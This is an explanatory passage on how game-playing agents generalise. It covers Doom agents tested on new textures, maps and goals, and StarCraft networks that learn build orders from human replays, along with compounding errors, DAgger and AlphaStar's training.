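The last row of the table shows the results for a larger network, which did better than the standard one in all four tests. In the complex maze with unseen textures, it scored 12.7, compared with 10.2 for the standard network. Its size is only one possible reason, because it also received a sharper image (128 × 128 pixels instead of 84 × 84) and trained for two and a half times as many updates.

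The experiment used only two mazes, so it gives more evidence about textures than about layouts. Each agent trained on only one floor plan, with up to 90 versions of its surfaces. A fair comparison would also need an agent trained on 90 floor plans.

### Changing the goal

Direct future prediction lets a user change the goal weights after training. To test whether the agent's behaviour would then change sensibly, Dosovitskiy and Koltun changed only the goal and kept the simple maze and its original textures.

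The experiment compared three agents. The first trained throughout on the usual weights. The second trained with new random weights between 0 and 1 in every episode, so ammunition, health and frags were always good, but their importance varied. The third trained with random weights between −1 and 1, so its goal was sometimes to lose health or avoid kills. Each cell below gives the average ammunition, health and frags at the end of an episode, and the brackets give the weights of the test goal in the same order.

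| Trained on | Usual mix (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Frags only (0, 0, 1) | Health only (0, 1, 0) | Save ammunition and health, avoid kills (1, 1, −1) | Use up ammunition (−1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 83.4 / 97.0 / 33.6 | 0.3 / −3.7 / 11.5 | 0.7 / 2.7 / 2.6 | 28.6 / −2.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / −8.3 / 1.7 |
| Random weights, 0 to 1 | 92.3 / 96.9 / 31.5 | 4.3 / 30.0 / 20.6 | 9.0 / 77.8 / 6.6 | 22.1 / 4.4 / 0.2 | 1.9 / −7.5 / 1.2 |
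| Random weights, −1 to 1 | 49.3 / 94.3 / 28.9 | 21.8 / 70.9 / 24.6 | 3.0 / 69.6 / 7.9 | 89.4 / 83.6 / 0.0 | 0.9 / −8.6 / 1.7 |

When the goal was health alone, the agent trained on one fixed goal finished with an average health of 2.7, so it must have died, or nearly died, in most episodes. The agent trained on weights between 0 and 1 finished at 77.8. With its usual goal, the fixed-goal agent had finished at 97.0, so it was able to stay healthy.

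A likely reason is that what happens in the seconds after an action depends on how the agent behaves next. The fixed-goal agent learned its forecasts while pursuing the usual mix of goals, collecting ammunition and shooting whatever attacked it. Once it stops doing these things, the forecasts no longer describe its future. With random goals, the network is trained to forecast the results of many kinds of behaviour, and because the goal is one of its inputs, it can adjust its forecasts to the behaviour that goal produces.

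Training helped most with goals inside the range it covered. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the agent's goal is to save ammunition and health and to avoid killing. The agent trained only on positive weights ended with a health of 4.4, while the agent whose training included negative weights ended with 83.6. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, this goal required extrapolation from the first agent and interpolation from the second. All three agents managed to use up their ammunition, which only requires firing.

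All three agents scored fewer frags (kills) when frags were their only goal than when they also had to look after their health and ammunition. The fixed-goal agent fell from 33.6 frags to 11.5, and it ended with almost no ammunition and an average health below zero. The agent looks less than four seconds ahead, so it often can't connect the bullets it collects now to the kills it makes later. The usual weights make up for this by treating ammunition and health as goals in themselves.

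The agents trained on random goals did only a little worse on the usual mix, scoring 31.5 and 28.9, compared with 33.6 for the agent trained only on that mix. But all of these goals are combinations of three numbers that the agent already tracked, so they are less new than a goal such as finding a key or reaching an exit would be.

### Arnold's three test maps

Lample and Chaplot trained a version of Arnold on ten deathmatch maps and tested it on three others, against the game's built-in opponents. They found that randomising the textures during training helped on new maps, but they don't say by how much. The figures below are averages per map for 15 minutes of play. "Both networks" means the complete agent, with its fighting and navigation networks.

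| | Training maps, both networks | Test maps, both networks | Test maps, fighting network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 92.2 | 94.7 | 62.3 |
| Kills | 66.8 | 43.0 | 32.0 |
| Deaths | 14.6 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Kill-to-death ratio | 4.58 | 6.94 | 3.12 |

Arnold's kill-to-death ratio was 6.94 on maps it had never seen, compared with 4.58 on its training maps. Its kills fell by 36%, but the ratio rose because its deaths fell by 59%, which can easily happen when an agent meets fewer enemies. Lample and Chaplot also point out that the test maps have fewer stairs and differences in height, which Arnold handles badly because it never learned to look up or down. They did not train an agent on the test maps, so nobody knows what a good score there would be. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's complex-maze agent also scored higher outside its training environment, but not as high as an agent trained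 there.

The last two columns are better evidence, since they compare the agent with and without the navigation network on the same unseen maps. Adding the network raised items collected from 62.3 to 94.7 and kills from 32.0 to 43.0. On the training maps, it raised items from 52.9 to 92.2. The gain was 32 items on the unseen maps and 39 on the training maps, so the network had learned some way of exploring that also works on unfamiliar maps.

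### Competitions on unknown maps

Wydmuch and colleagues explain that the unknown-map track of the 2016 and 2017 competitions differed from the known-map track in starting weapon as well as maps. Agents began with a pistol instead of a rocket launcher and had to find better weapons. In 2016 the three maps were large, with open spaces where accurate aim mattered more. In 2017 the organisers drew five smaller maps at random from packs that Doom players rated highly.

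Dosovitskiy and Koltun entered an agent called IntelAct, which they had trained in much the same way as the larger network in the first table. They programmed only its choice of weapon by hand. These were the top four each year.

| Year and place | Agent | Frags | Deaths | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 1st | IntelAct | 256 | 83 | 41 |
| 2016, 2nd | Arnold | 164 | 5 | 3 |
| 2016, 3rd | TUHO | 51 | 77 | 22 |
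| 2016, 4th | ColbyMules | 18 | 129 | 8 |
| 2017, 1st | Arnold4 | 275 | 220 | 0 |
| 2017, 2nd | YanShi | 273 | 186 | 2 |
| 2017, 3rd | IntelAct | 221 | 247 | 20 |
| 2017, 4th | Marvin | 193 | 195 | 23 |

In 2016, the agents' scores were much more spread out on the unknown maps than on the known map. TUHO scored 56% as many frags as the winner on the known map and 20% as many as the winner on the unknown maps. For another agent, 5vision, the figures were 25% and 5%. TUHO had trained on only four maps, whereas IntelAct had trained on many retextured versions and Arnold on ten maps with random textures. The ranking fits the idea that variety in training helps, but it can't prove it, because the agents also differed in their algorithms, rewards and amount of hand-written code.

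The competitions also don't show how much skill the agents lost, because the weapons and maps differed between the tracks and no team trained an agent on the unknown maps for comparison. The organisers' observations of the agents' behaviour are more useful.

In 2016 the organisers saw agents circle around one spot and wait for targets to appear, especially on the large unknown maps. Agents met more often on the smaller maps of 2017, but they often walked past one another and, as in 2016, didn't give chase. These habits are probably weak evidence about transfer. The organisers attributed the lack of pursuit to little or no memory, which would handicap agents just as much on a familiar map. Circling matters less where enemies are always close by, so the small known map may have hidden the problem.

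Firing at walls is a clearer case of failed transfer. In 2017, certain textures made some agents shoot wildly at walls, and the organisers thought these agents lacked training. The accuracy of one agent, Turmio, varied widely between maps. On one of the five maps it fired 873 shots. An opponent was in view for 8% of them, and about 2% did damage. On another map, an opponent was in view for 76% of its shots, and 39% did damage. The organisers don't name the agents that fired at walls, so texture may not be what misled Turmio, but its figures are what one would expect from such an agent.

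Six teams entered both tracks in 2017. For four of them, the share of shots fired with an opponent in view was lower on the unknown maps. DoomNet's share fell from 64% to 40%, for instance, while YanShi's rose from 41% to 76%, the highest in the track. YanShi's enemy detector doesn't depend on having memorised a map, and neither does its mapping algorithm, which builds a plan of any building as the agent moves through it. The YanShi team also used different versions of its agent in the two tracks, so the improvement is partly due to the change of agent.

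Agents also struggled against opponents that crouched. Arnold crouched all the time in 2016 and died only five times in two hours of play on the unknown maps. Wydmuch and colleagues suggest that the other agents had probably never met a crouching player in training and so didn't know how to respond. If so, they failed because the opponent's behaviour was new to them, just as the agent in the simple maze failed because the textures were new. But the other agents also couldn't aim downwards, and more experience with crouching players would not have changed that.

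### Later tests in Doom

Later researchers built sets of Doom levels to measure generalisation. In *MazeExplorer*, Harries, Lee and colleagues had agents collect keys in mazes and tested them on unseen maps. They found that randomising aspects of the environment during training can improve scores on those maps. This extends Dosovitskiy and Koltun's result from fighting to navigation.

*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) arranges the changes in order of difficulty. The benchmark has four tasks, each with five levels: surviving in the middle of an arena, collecting medical kits, hunting enemies and dodging projectiles. Level 0 is the ordinary version, and higher levels combine more changes. In the arena, for example, level 2 has stone walls and flying enemies, and level 3 has mossy bricks and flying enemies of a different size. On the project's code page, Tomilin also lists obstacles,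 faster enemies and a higher or lower viewpoint for the agent.

Tomilin and colleagues report that some popular algorithms failed in the modified environments, and that the levels' difficulty for these algorithms followed the intended order. The failures are therefore not limited to one method or one pair of mazes. But LevDoom tests something different from the cross-test table. It mostly changes appearance, but it also changes the rules with faster enemies and the layout with obstacles. When an agent fails at a level that combines several changes, we can't tell from its score which change was responsible.

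Two papers from 2025 again change only the walls. In *From Sparse to Dense*, the agent starts in the corner of a square room and has to reach the right object, a card or a skull. It gains 10 points for the right one and loses 1 for the wrong one. The room has three wall textures in training and three different ones in the test. Each object comes in three colours, so that the agent can't succeed by memorising a colour.

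*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tries to improve the agent's input by labelling every pixel with the kind of thing it shows, such as a wall or an enemy. If the labels are right, a wall gets the same label whatever its colour, which would remove the problem of new textures but not that of new layouts. The agent trains on one deathmatch map. For comparison, the experiment adds two other maps and two versions of the training map, one with new wall textures and one that also has moss on the floor. The network that produces the labels was also trained only on the original map, so new textures could mislead it as they misled the earlier agents.

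Some recent Doom research uses "generalisation" to mean that a learning method works on several tasks, rather than that a trained agent's skill transfers to new ones. *Gunner* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) presents an agent, also called Gunner, that builds on Arnold's design. It scored 312 frags in 15-minute deathmatches, compared with 254 for a recurrent DQN. To test generalisation, Sun and Zhang ran the algorithm in two other Doom scenarios, where it learned each task from scratch. DQN's 49 Atari games tested the learning method in the same way.

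The largest change is to test an agent that has never trained on Doom. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on many games and tests it in environments left out of its training, including ViZDoom. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) also tests game-trained policies in ViZDoom zero-shot, over 50 episodes per map. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that connects images and written instructions to actions. The policy struggled to find enemies outside its view because, like Dosovitskiy and Koltun's agent, it acts on a single frame and can't keep track of where it has searched or seen supplies.

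## How does a network learn build orders from human StarCraft replays?

Plaat points out that in StarCraft, an early choice of what to build may only show its effect when the armies meet much later. An agent therefore can't do well just by reacting to the last few seconds, as it can in Doom.

Players distinguish between micromanagement and macromanagement. Micromanagement is the control of individual units, such as where they walk and what they shoot at. Macromanagement is the overall strategy, above all the decision of what to produce next. Khan, Hassan and Sukthankar (2021), in *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction*, repeat a rule of thumb from an earlier survey that a good macro player has the larger army and a good micro player keeps units alive longer.

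A build order is the sequence in which a player produces units, buildings and upgrades. Elnabarawy, Arroyo and Wunsch (2020), in *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to an opening in chess. *TacticCraft* (2025) gives an example for the Zerg, one of the three races in StarCraft II, the 2010 sequel. After 12 seconds, the player makes an Overlord, which raises the limit on the number of units. The player then adds a second base (0:48), the building that unlocks the first fighting units (1:09) and a gas extractor (1:21). A player who takes the second base later can attack sooner but will have less income in the long run.

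The right build order depends on what the opponent is making. If the opponent is making flying units, for example, an army that can only hit ground targets is a poor choice. But players mostly can't see the opponent, because fog of war hides every area where they have no units or buildings, so they send out scouts and infer the rest from what the scouts find. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2017) found in *MSC*, a collection of StarCraft II replays, that players see more of the enemy as a game goes on but still know nothing about more than half of what the enemy has built.

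In 2017, networks could not yet learn both kinds of work at once. Wu and colleagues report that a network trained with A3C, the method used to train the Doom agent F1, could not win a single game of StarCraft II against the easiest built-in opponent. Justesen and Risi therefore trained a network only to choose what to produce next, and left everything else to an existing program. Earlier researchers had used replays to forecast what an opponent would build, but a programmer still had to decide how to respond to the forecast.

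### From replay files to training examples

A StarCraft replay file contains the players' orders but not the resulting positions, so researchers have to run the game again with the same orders to recover the positions. Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) did this in *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering* for 7,649 one-on-one games from professional leagues and international tournaments. The 2,408 games between the Protoss and Terran races averaged 26 minutes and about 33,000 orders.

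Justesen and Risi used a database that other researchers had built from this collection by recording the changes in each game about once a second. They kept three kinds of event from the Protoss player's perspective: the player produces something, a unit or building is destroyed, or the player sees something that belongs to the enemy. A simple simulator runs through these events and keeps a tally. Each time the player produces something, the simulator saves the current tally (the state) and the player's choice (the action) as a training example.

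The 2,005 games gave 789,571 pairs, about 394 per game, or roughly one production decision every four seconds. The dataset excludes six replays in which the Protoss player used a rare spell to take over a Terran worker and could then produce Terran buildings and units. The tally counts enemy material only if the player has seen it, so the network also has to deal with the fog of war.

Justesen and Risi use "build" to mean anything a player can produce, whether a unit, building, technology or upgrade. The Protoss have 58 builds. The state consists of 210 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

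| Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 32 | the player's units and buildings, by type |
| 7 | technologies the player has researched |
| 19 | upgrades the player has researched |
| 58 | how many of each build are in production |
| 58 | how far production of each build has got |
| 33 | enemy units and buildings the player has seen, by type |
| 3 | supply: in use, maximum, and left over |

Supply is the game's limit on the size of an army and its workforce, and Protoss players raise it by building pylons.

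The network's input is a list that contains no pixels or map. It can show that the player owns twelve dragoons (walking machines that shoot from a distance), but not whether they are at home or outside the enemy's base. It also omits the game time and the player's unspent minerals and gas. Two situations that look very different to a person can therefore produce identical inputs.

The list keeps track of enemies that are out of sight, which the Doom agents needed memory to do. If a scout saw three enemy tanks five minutes ago, the list still counts them unless the player has since seen them destroyed. Justesen and Risi concluded that their network needed no memory of its own.

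### The network and its loss

The network is small, with 210 inputs, four hidden layers of 128 units each, and 58 outputs, one for each build. Every unit is connected to every unit in the layer before it, which makes about 84,000 adjustable parameters. Convolutional filters would not help, because neighbouring entries in the input list have no spatial relation to each other.

The last layer first produces a score $z_i$ for each build, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

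$$y_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{58} e^{z_j}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{58} y'_i \log y_i$$

where $y'_i$ is 1 for the build that the human chose and 0 for the other 57. All the terms but one vanish, which leaves $-\log y_i$ for the human's choice.

Suppose that in some state the network gives a probability of 40% to a probe (the Protoss worker), 25% to a dragoon, 15% to a zealot (a soldier that fights hand to hand), 12% to a pylon and 8% to an observer (a flying scout). The human built a dragoon, so the loss is $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is $y_i - y'_i$, which is 0.40 for the probe and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for the dragoon. Training moves the weights against the slope, so the dragoon's score goes up and the other four scores go down, the probe's the most. If the dragoon's probability rises to 27%, the loss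 falls to 1.31.

Justesen and Risi trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the other 20%. They did not shuffle the pairs before the split, so that pairs from one game would not end up in both sets. Two states a few seconds apart are almost the same, so a network could otherwise do well on the test by remembering the games it had trained on.

### How well it predicted the experts

The top-1 error is the share of test states in which the human did not choose the build the network predicted as most likely. The top-3 error is the share in which the human's choice was not among the network's three most likely builds. In the example above, the network makes a top-1 error but not a top-3 error.

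| What the network receives | Top-1 error | Top-3 error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.6% | 22.9% |
| Everything except enemy material | 58.2% | 24.9% |
| Own finished material and enemy material | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| Own finished material only | 60.8% | 26.6% |
| Nothing (always predicts a probe) | 73.9% | 73.9% |

Always predicting a probe, the most common build, is wrong 73.9% of the time, and the full network lowers this by 19 points. Most of the improvement comes from the player's own finished units, buildings and research, which alone bring the error down to 60.8%. What players build next depends largely on what they already have, because the rules allow many builds only after others and players tend to follow established sequences. Removing the enemy's material from the input adds 3.6 points to the error, so experts also respond to what they see of the opponent.

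Justesen and Risi also examined the network's predictions about when to build a second base. When the player had one base, the network gave a second a higher probability once the player had around 20 to 30 probes, which is when people usually expand. The probability also had a smaller peak at 11 or 12 probes, which matches a known opening in which the player expands before building anything that trains soldiers.

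An error of 54.6% sounds poor, but no predictor could get it down to zero. Imagine that 100 experts reach the state in the example, and that 40 build a probe, 25 a dragoon, 15 a zealot, 12 a pylon and 8 an observer. The best possible single prediction is a probe, and it is wrong 60 times. In general, the lowest top-1 error that any predictor can reach is

$$E_{\min} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a p(a \mid s)\right]$$

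where $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of experts who choose build $a$ in state $s$. It is zero only if all experts always agree. They don't, though some of the apparent disagreement must come from things missing from the list, such as the minerals in the bank. Nobody knows $E_{\min}$ for StarCraft, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 54.6% a better network could remove.

The loss is more informative than the error here. A network whose probabilities match the experts' shares exactly has an average loss of 1.45 in this state. One that gives the probe 96% and the other four builds 1% each has the same top-1 error but an average loss of 2.78. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce how often experts make each choice, not just to find the most common one.

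Khan and colleagues think the network's design explains much of the error, and they call the 54.6% unsurprising for a network that can't use the sequence of events. The list shows what a player has built but not when or in what order, so their explanation is plausible, though later results don't settle it. Wu and colleagues used networks with memory on StarCraft II and predicted the next action correctly 74–76% of the time. *SC-Phi2* (Khan and Sukthankar, 2024) reached 77–80% on the same collection with a small language model. But "do nothing" is a possible answer in that collection, and Wu and colleagues sampled the examples so that it is about as common as all the real builds combined, which means a program that always gave that answer would be right about half the time.

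Justesen and Risi suggested adding map positions to the input. Wu and colleagues combined their lists with map layers and got 70–75% accuracy, slightly lower than with the lists alone. The combined network was smaller, so this is only weak evidence against adding positions.

The learned choices are also specific to the races in the match. Khan and Sukthankar trained three networks on games between players of the same race, and the networks were right 77–78% of the time on such games. Without further training, they were right 51–53% of the time on games in which one of the two races was different, while networks trained on those pairings reached 79–80%. Justesen and Risi trained their network on Protoss against Terran and tested it in play only in that pairing.

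### Putting the network into a bot

Justesen and Risi tested whether the predictions were good enough to play with by putting the network into UAlbertaBot, an open-source StarCraft program by David Churchill that had won a major competition for such bots in 2013. One of its modules, the production manager, selects what to make. Normally it searches for a fast way to reach a fixed goal. In the new version, it sends the network a description of the game each time it needs another build, and the network returns a prediction. The other modules still place the buildings and control the army.

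UAlbertaBot couldn't handle some of the advanced units, so Justesen and Risi removed six of them from the network's outputs and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared a greedy rule, which always picks the most likely build, with a probabilistic rule, which draws a build at random according to the probabilities. They tested each rule in 100 games against StarCraft's built-in Terran opponent on one two-player map, Astral Balance.

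| How the bot chose its builds | Opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Network, probabilistic | built-in Terran | 68% |
| Network, probabilistic, enemy inputs set to zero | built-in Terran | 59% |
| Network, greedy | built-in Terran | 53% |
| At random | built-in Terran | 0% |
| Scripted dragoon rush | built-in Terran | 100% |
| Network, probabilistic | UAlbertaBot with a scripted marine rush | 45% |

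UAlbertaBot's best opening as Terran was the marine rush, an early attack with a quickly assembled army of basic infantry. A 45% win rate over 100 games is therefore respectable for a network that had learned only by copying people. The 0% win rate for random builds shows that the bot's other modules can't win if production makes no sense.

The drop from 68% to 59%, which Justesen and Risi take as further evidence that information about the enemy matters, could easily be chance. With 100 games in each condition, the standard error of this 9-point difference is about 7 points. The test also differs from the one in the table of errors, for which they trained a new network without the enemy's material. This time they used the network that had trained with it and set those inputs to zero, as if the player had seen no enemy at all. That must be rare in the replays once the armies have fought,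 so the network may have played worse because its input was misleading and not just incomplete.

### Why choosing at random worked better

The 15-point gap between the probabilistic and the greedy rule is less likely to be due to chance, and the makeup of the bot's armies may explain it. The bot made an average of 33 dragoons and 1.5 zealots per game with the greedy rule, compared with 17 dragoons and 15 zealots with the probabilistic rule. Protoss players often want a good mix of the two. If experts in some state build dragoons 30% of the time and zealots 25%, a greedy bot always builds a dragoon in states like that, so it doesn't reproduce the experts' mix.

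The greedy bot never researched any upgrades. A player researches a given upgrade only once among hundreds of production decisions, so in any one state another choice is nearly always more likely. The probabilistic bot researched faster legs for its zealots in about a third of its games, but it almost never improved their weapons or armour.

So the greedy rule doesn't play like a typical expert, even though it always makes the most typical choice. The probabilistic rule comes closer because it uses all the probabilities the network learned. Justesen and Risi add that random choices are harder for an opponent to predict. That probably helped little here, since the built-in opponent hardly varies its strategy.

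Drawing each build separately doesn't commit the bot to one plan, so it can follow a build that suits one strategy with a build that suits another. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, dealt with a similar problem in StarCraft II. They sorted professional replays into three groups by the kinds of units in the army and trained a separate language model on each group. Each model proposes builds for the next three minutes, and another language model, the planner, merges the proposals into one plan. Playing Protoss against the built-in Zerg opponent at difficulty level 7, this system won 82% of its games, while a single, larger model with the same planner won 20%. When they sorted the replays by opening instead of by units, the three models won no games at level 7, so dividing the data helps only if the groups are the right ones.

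### Accurate predictions and weak play

The network's error was less than one percentage point higher on the test games than on the games it had trained on, so by the usual measure it generalised almost perfectly to new games between experts. But the bot lost a third of its games against an opponent that Justesen and Risi describe as a challenge only for beginners, and that they had expected it to beat nearly every time.

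Some of the losses were caused by weaknesses in UAlbertaBot itself. It sometimes couldn't put up any more buildings, possibly because its main base was full, and it controlled its units badly once it had several bases and groups to manage. The network's choices often put it in that position, because the network had learned to expand and build a larger army when ahead rather than risk an early attack, as skilled players tend to do. Its games therefore lasted longer, into the phase that the bot played worst.

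The dragoon rush used the same unit control and won every game because it finished early. By copying experts, the bot learned a strategy for players who can manage five bases at once, but a cruder strategy suited it better. This also makes the win rates hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues warn that a match between bots can't show which production method is better, because one method may just fit the rest of the bot better. By that argument, the 68% win rate measures the network and UAlbertaBot together, and a more capable bot might have won more often with the same network.

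The network also made bad decisions. Late in a few games, the greedy version ordered around 20 pylons in a row. Justesen and Risi suspect that such faults came from removing the advanced units from the outputs. If experts in those states would mostly have built carriers or high templars, the network could only choose something that few of them would have built. The greedy rule makes this worse because it repeats the same choice for as long as the input hardly changes.

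The test error could not reveal any of this. It gives every decision the same weight, and about a quarter of the decisions are to build probes, so twenty useless pylons in one game hardly affect the average. Also, every state in the test comes from a game in which an expert made all the earlier choices. When the network plays, it continues from its own choices, so one odd decision can lead to a state where it makes an even odder one.

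Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast with a far larger network. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to imitate professional replays and had it choose builds without a planner, while fixed rules controlled the units. It won 90% of its games against the built-in opponent at level 4, 15% at level 7 and none at level 8 or above. They judged their systems by games won because many other measures in use did not track winning closely.

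Justesen and Risi proposed following imitation with reinforcement learning, so that the network could adjust its builds to what the bot could carry out. The replays would still be useful, because a network that starts from them tries sensible builds from the beginning. AlphaStar later combined imitation and reinforcement learning to play the full game of StarCraft II.

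## What happens when play leaves the situations in the replays?

When a network like Justesen and Risi's plays the game, its own choices can lead it into situations that no expert reached. The replays don't show how to get out of them, so another bad choice becomes more likely. Researchers call this problem compounding errors.

### How mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. It applies to a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 (nothing went wrong) and 1 (the worst possible). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches.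 Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the imitator has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that remain.

Two hypothetical agents each make a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, and are compared with an expert whose penalty is zero. The first agent recovers at once, so each mistake adds a penalty of 1. The second never recovers, so it receives a penalty of 1 at every step from its first mistake onwards.

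| Steps in the game | Expected cost, recovers at once | Expected cost, never recovers | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

When the game becomes twice as long, the first agent makes twice as many mistakes in total, and the second makes nearly four times as many. Both agents would have the same error rate if tested on recorded expert games.

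The bound describes the worst case, which does occur in some tasks, but it is of little use for a network that often disagrees with the expert. Justesen and Risi's network predicted about 394 production decisions per recorded game, with an error rate of 54.6%. At that rate the bound allows a total penalty of about 85,000, although a game of 394 steps can't have a penalty above 394. For games of this length, the bound is informative only when the error rate is below about 0.25%.

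How much damage a mistake does depends on whether the player can recover. Ross and colleagues express this with a second bound, $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A surplus pylon in StarCraft is easy to recover from, so $u$ is small for that mistake. If $u$ stays small throughout, the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the game. However, $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which can't be measured from recordings of experts.

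### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to collect the missing examples. The expert plays first, and the network learns to imitate those games. The network then plays, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the original examples, trains a new network on the whole collection, and repeats. In the early rounds, the expert can take over some of the actions, so that a poor first network doesn't fill the collection with situations that a better one would never reach.

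For a game with $T$ steps, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ is enough to guarantee a network that makes few errors in the situations its own play leads to. The guarantee assumes that some network of the chosen design can imitate the expert well in all the situations collected, that play in each round is unlimited, and that the loss function is convex, which is generally not true for deep networks. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

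A fixed collection of replays doesn't include an expert's choices for the new situations a network creates. Re-running the recorded orders recreates the original match, but if a network orders a different building three minutes in, the match changes and the remaining orders soon no longer fit it. The professional who played the original game isn't available to say what to do instead. Even a willing expert might have to label hundreds of production decisions for one game, and far more if the network also controlled the units.

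### One network, many strategies

Researchers who can't ask the expert again can still choose which part of the recorded play to imitate. In *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019) trained a build-order network on 7,777 StarCraft II replays of Terran against Zerg. For each replay, they calculated the share of the army made up by each of the 15 Terran unit types, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these shares to two numbers. Replays with similar armies have similar numbers.

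The network receives these two numbers along with the usual list of units, resources and observed enemies. In training, the numbers describe the replay each example came from. The user sets them when the network plays, and it builds the sort of army they describe. It therefore keeps to one strategy for a whole game, which Justesen and Risi's earlier bot could not do.

For comparison, Justesen and colleagues sorted the replays by army and trained separate networks on four groups, each with 74 to 189 replays. All the networks chose builds for the same simple scripted bot. The bot played 100 games per condition against the built-in Easy Zerg opponent on one map. Accuracy in the table is the share of test examples, taken from the group's own replays, for which the network predicted the human's action.

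| Army | Separate network, accuracy | Separate network, games won | Single network told the strategy, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellions and Cyclones (early attack with vehicles) | 32.6% | 3 | 27 |
| Marines only | 71.3% | 7 | 76 |
| Many Marines, some Siege Tanks | 45.7% | 18 | 47 |
| Mixed, with Widow Mines | 45.9% | 0 | 16 |

An ordinary imitation network, trained on all the replays without the two numbers, had an accuracy of 48.1% and won 41 games. The single network with the two numbers had nearly the same accuracy, 48.2%, but won between 16 and 76 games depending on the strategy.

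The network trained only on Marine games is the clearest example of a network that predicted accurately but played poorly. It predicted its own group of players better than any other network did, probably because players who build only Marines are easy to predict, but it won just 7 games. The single network won 76 with the same strategy. Justesen and colleagues suspect that the small groups covered too few situations, so the separate networks couldn't handle those that came up in play. The single network had learned from all 7,777 games and could draw on what players with other armies had done.

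They also let the program find the best strategy by itself. Between games, it chose among the four options with UCB1, a standard rule for balancing options that have done well against options it has hardly tried. The rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{X}_j$ is the share of games won with option $j$, $n_j$ is how often the program has used it, $t$ is the number of games so far, and $C$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the program has played 20 games. An option with 6 wins in 8 games gets 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. One with 1 win in 3 gets 0.33 + 1.41 = 1.74, so the program tries the weaker option again, in case its poor record was bad luck.

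The adaptive version won 61 of 100 games. It played the Marine strategy in 59 of them and won 47 of those. It used most of the other 41 games to find out that the alternatives were worse. Like the dragoon rush in the earlier bot, the Marine attack may have won because it suited a crude bot, and Justesen and colleagues stress that the method adapts to the bot's own peculiarities as well as to the opponent. The strategy changes only between games, so the method can't correct a mistake within a game.

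### AlphaStar's inputs and its first teacher

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, first learned by imitation and then practised in situations that arose from its own play. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe a network that controls everything from build orders to individual units.

AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of the units it can observe, with their attributes, rather than the screen image. Enemy units appear on the list only if the agent's own units can see them, and some of their attributes are missing when they are outside the camera view, so the agent has to move the camera as a person does. This input shows where things are, unlike the 210 numbers of Justesen and Risi's network, and already identifies them, which a Doom frame does not. The network also has a memory of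 the game so far. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next, which gives about $10^{26}$ possibilities. A limit of about 22 actions per five seconds keeps the agent from winning through inhuman speed.

AlphaStar agents played worse with the camera restriction. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news report on an earlier version, says that the ten agents that won could in effect see the whole map at once. A new agent with a restricted view lost to the professional player MaNa. One game is weak evidence, but Vinyals and colleagues later found that agents trained only by imitation beat the game's Elite opponent 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it.

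In the first stage of training, AlphaStar learned to predict people's actions from replays, of which there were 971,000 according to *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021). For part of this training, the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, such as the build order, which served a similar purpose to the two numbers in the repertoire study.

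After this stage alone, AlphaStar reached an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service, which put it above 84% of ranked players. A game involves thousands of actions, so AlphaStar could not have done this if one slip usually ruined everything that followed. With enough recordings, imitation can do far better than the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

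### Reward and a league of opponents

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. The agent now visited the situations that its own actions led to, and the outcome of the game showed whether it had handled them well, so no expert had to label every state. But reward alone works poorly for finding new strategies. As Vinyals and colleagues explain, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first tries air units, so it gives them up before learning to use them.

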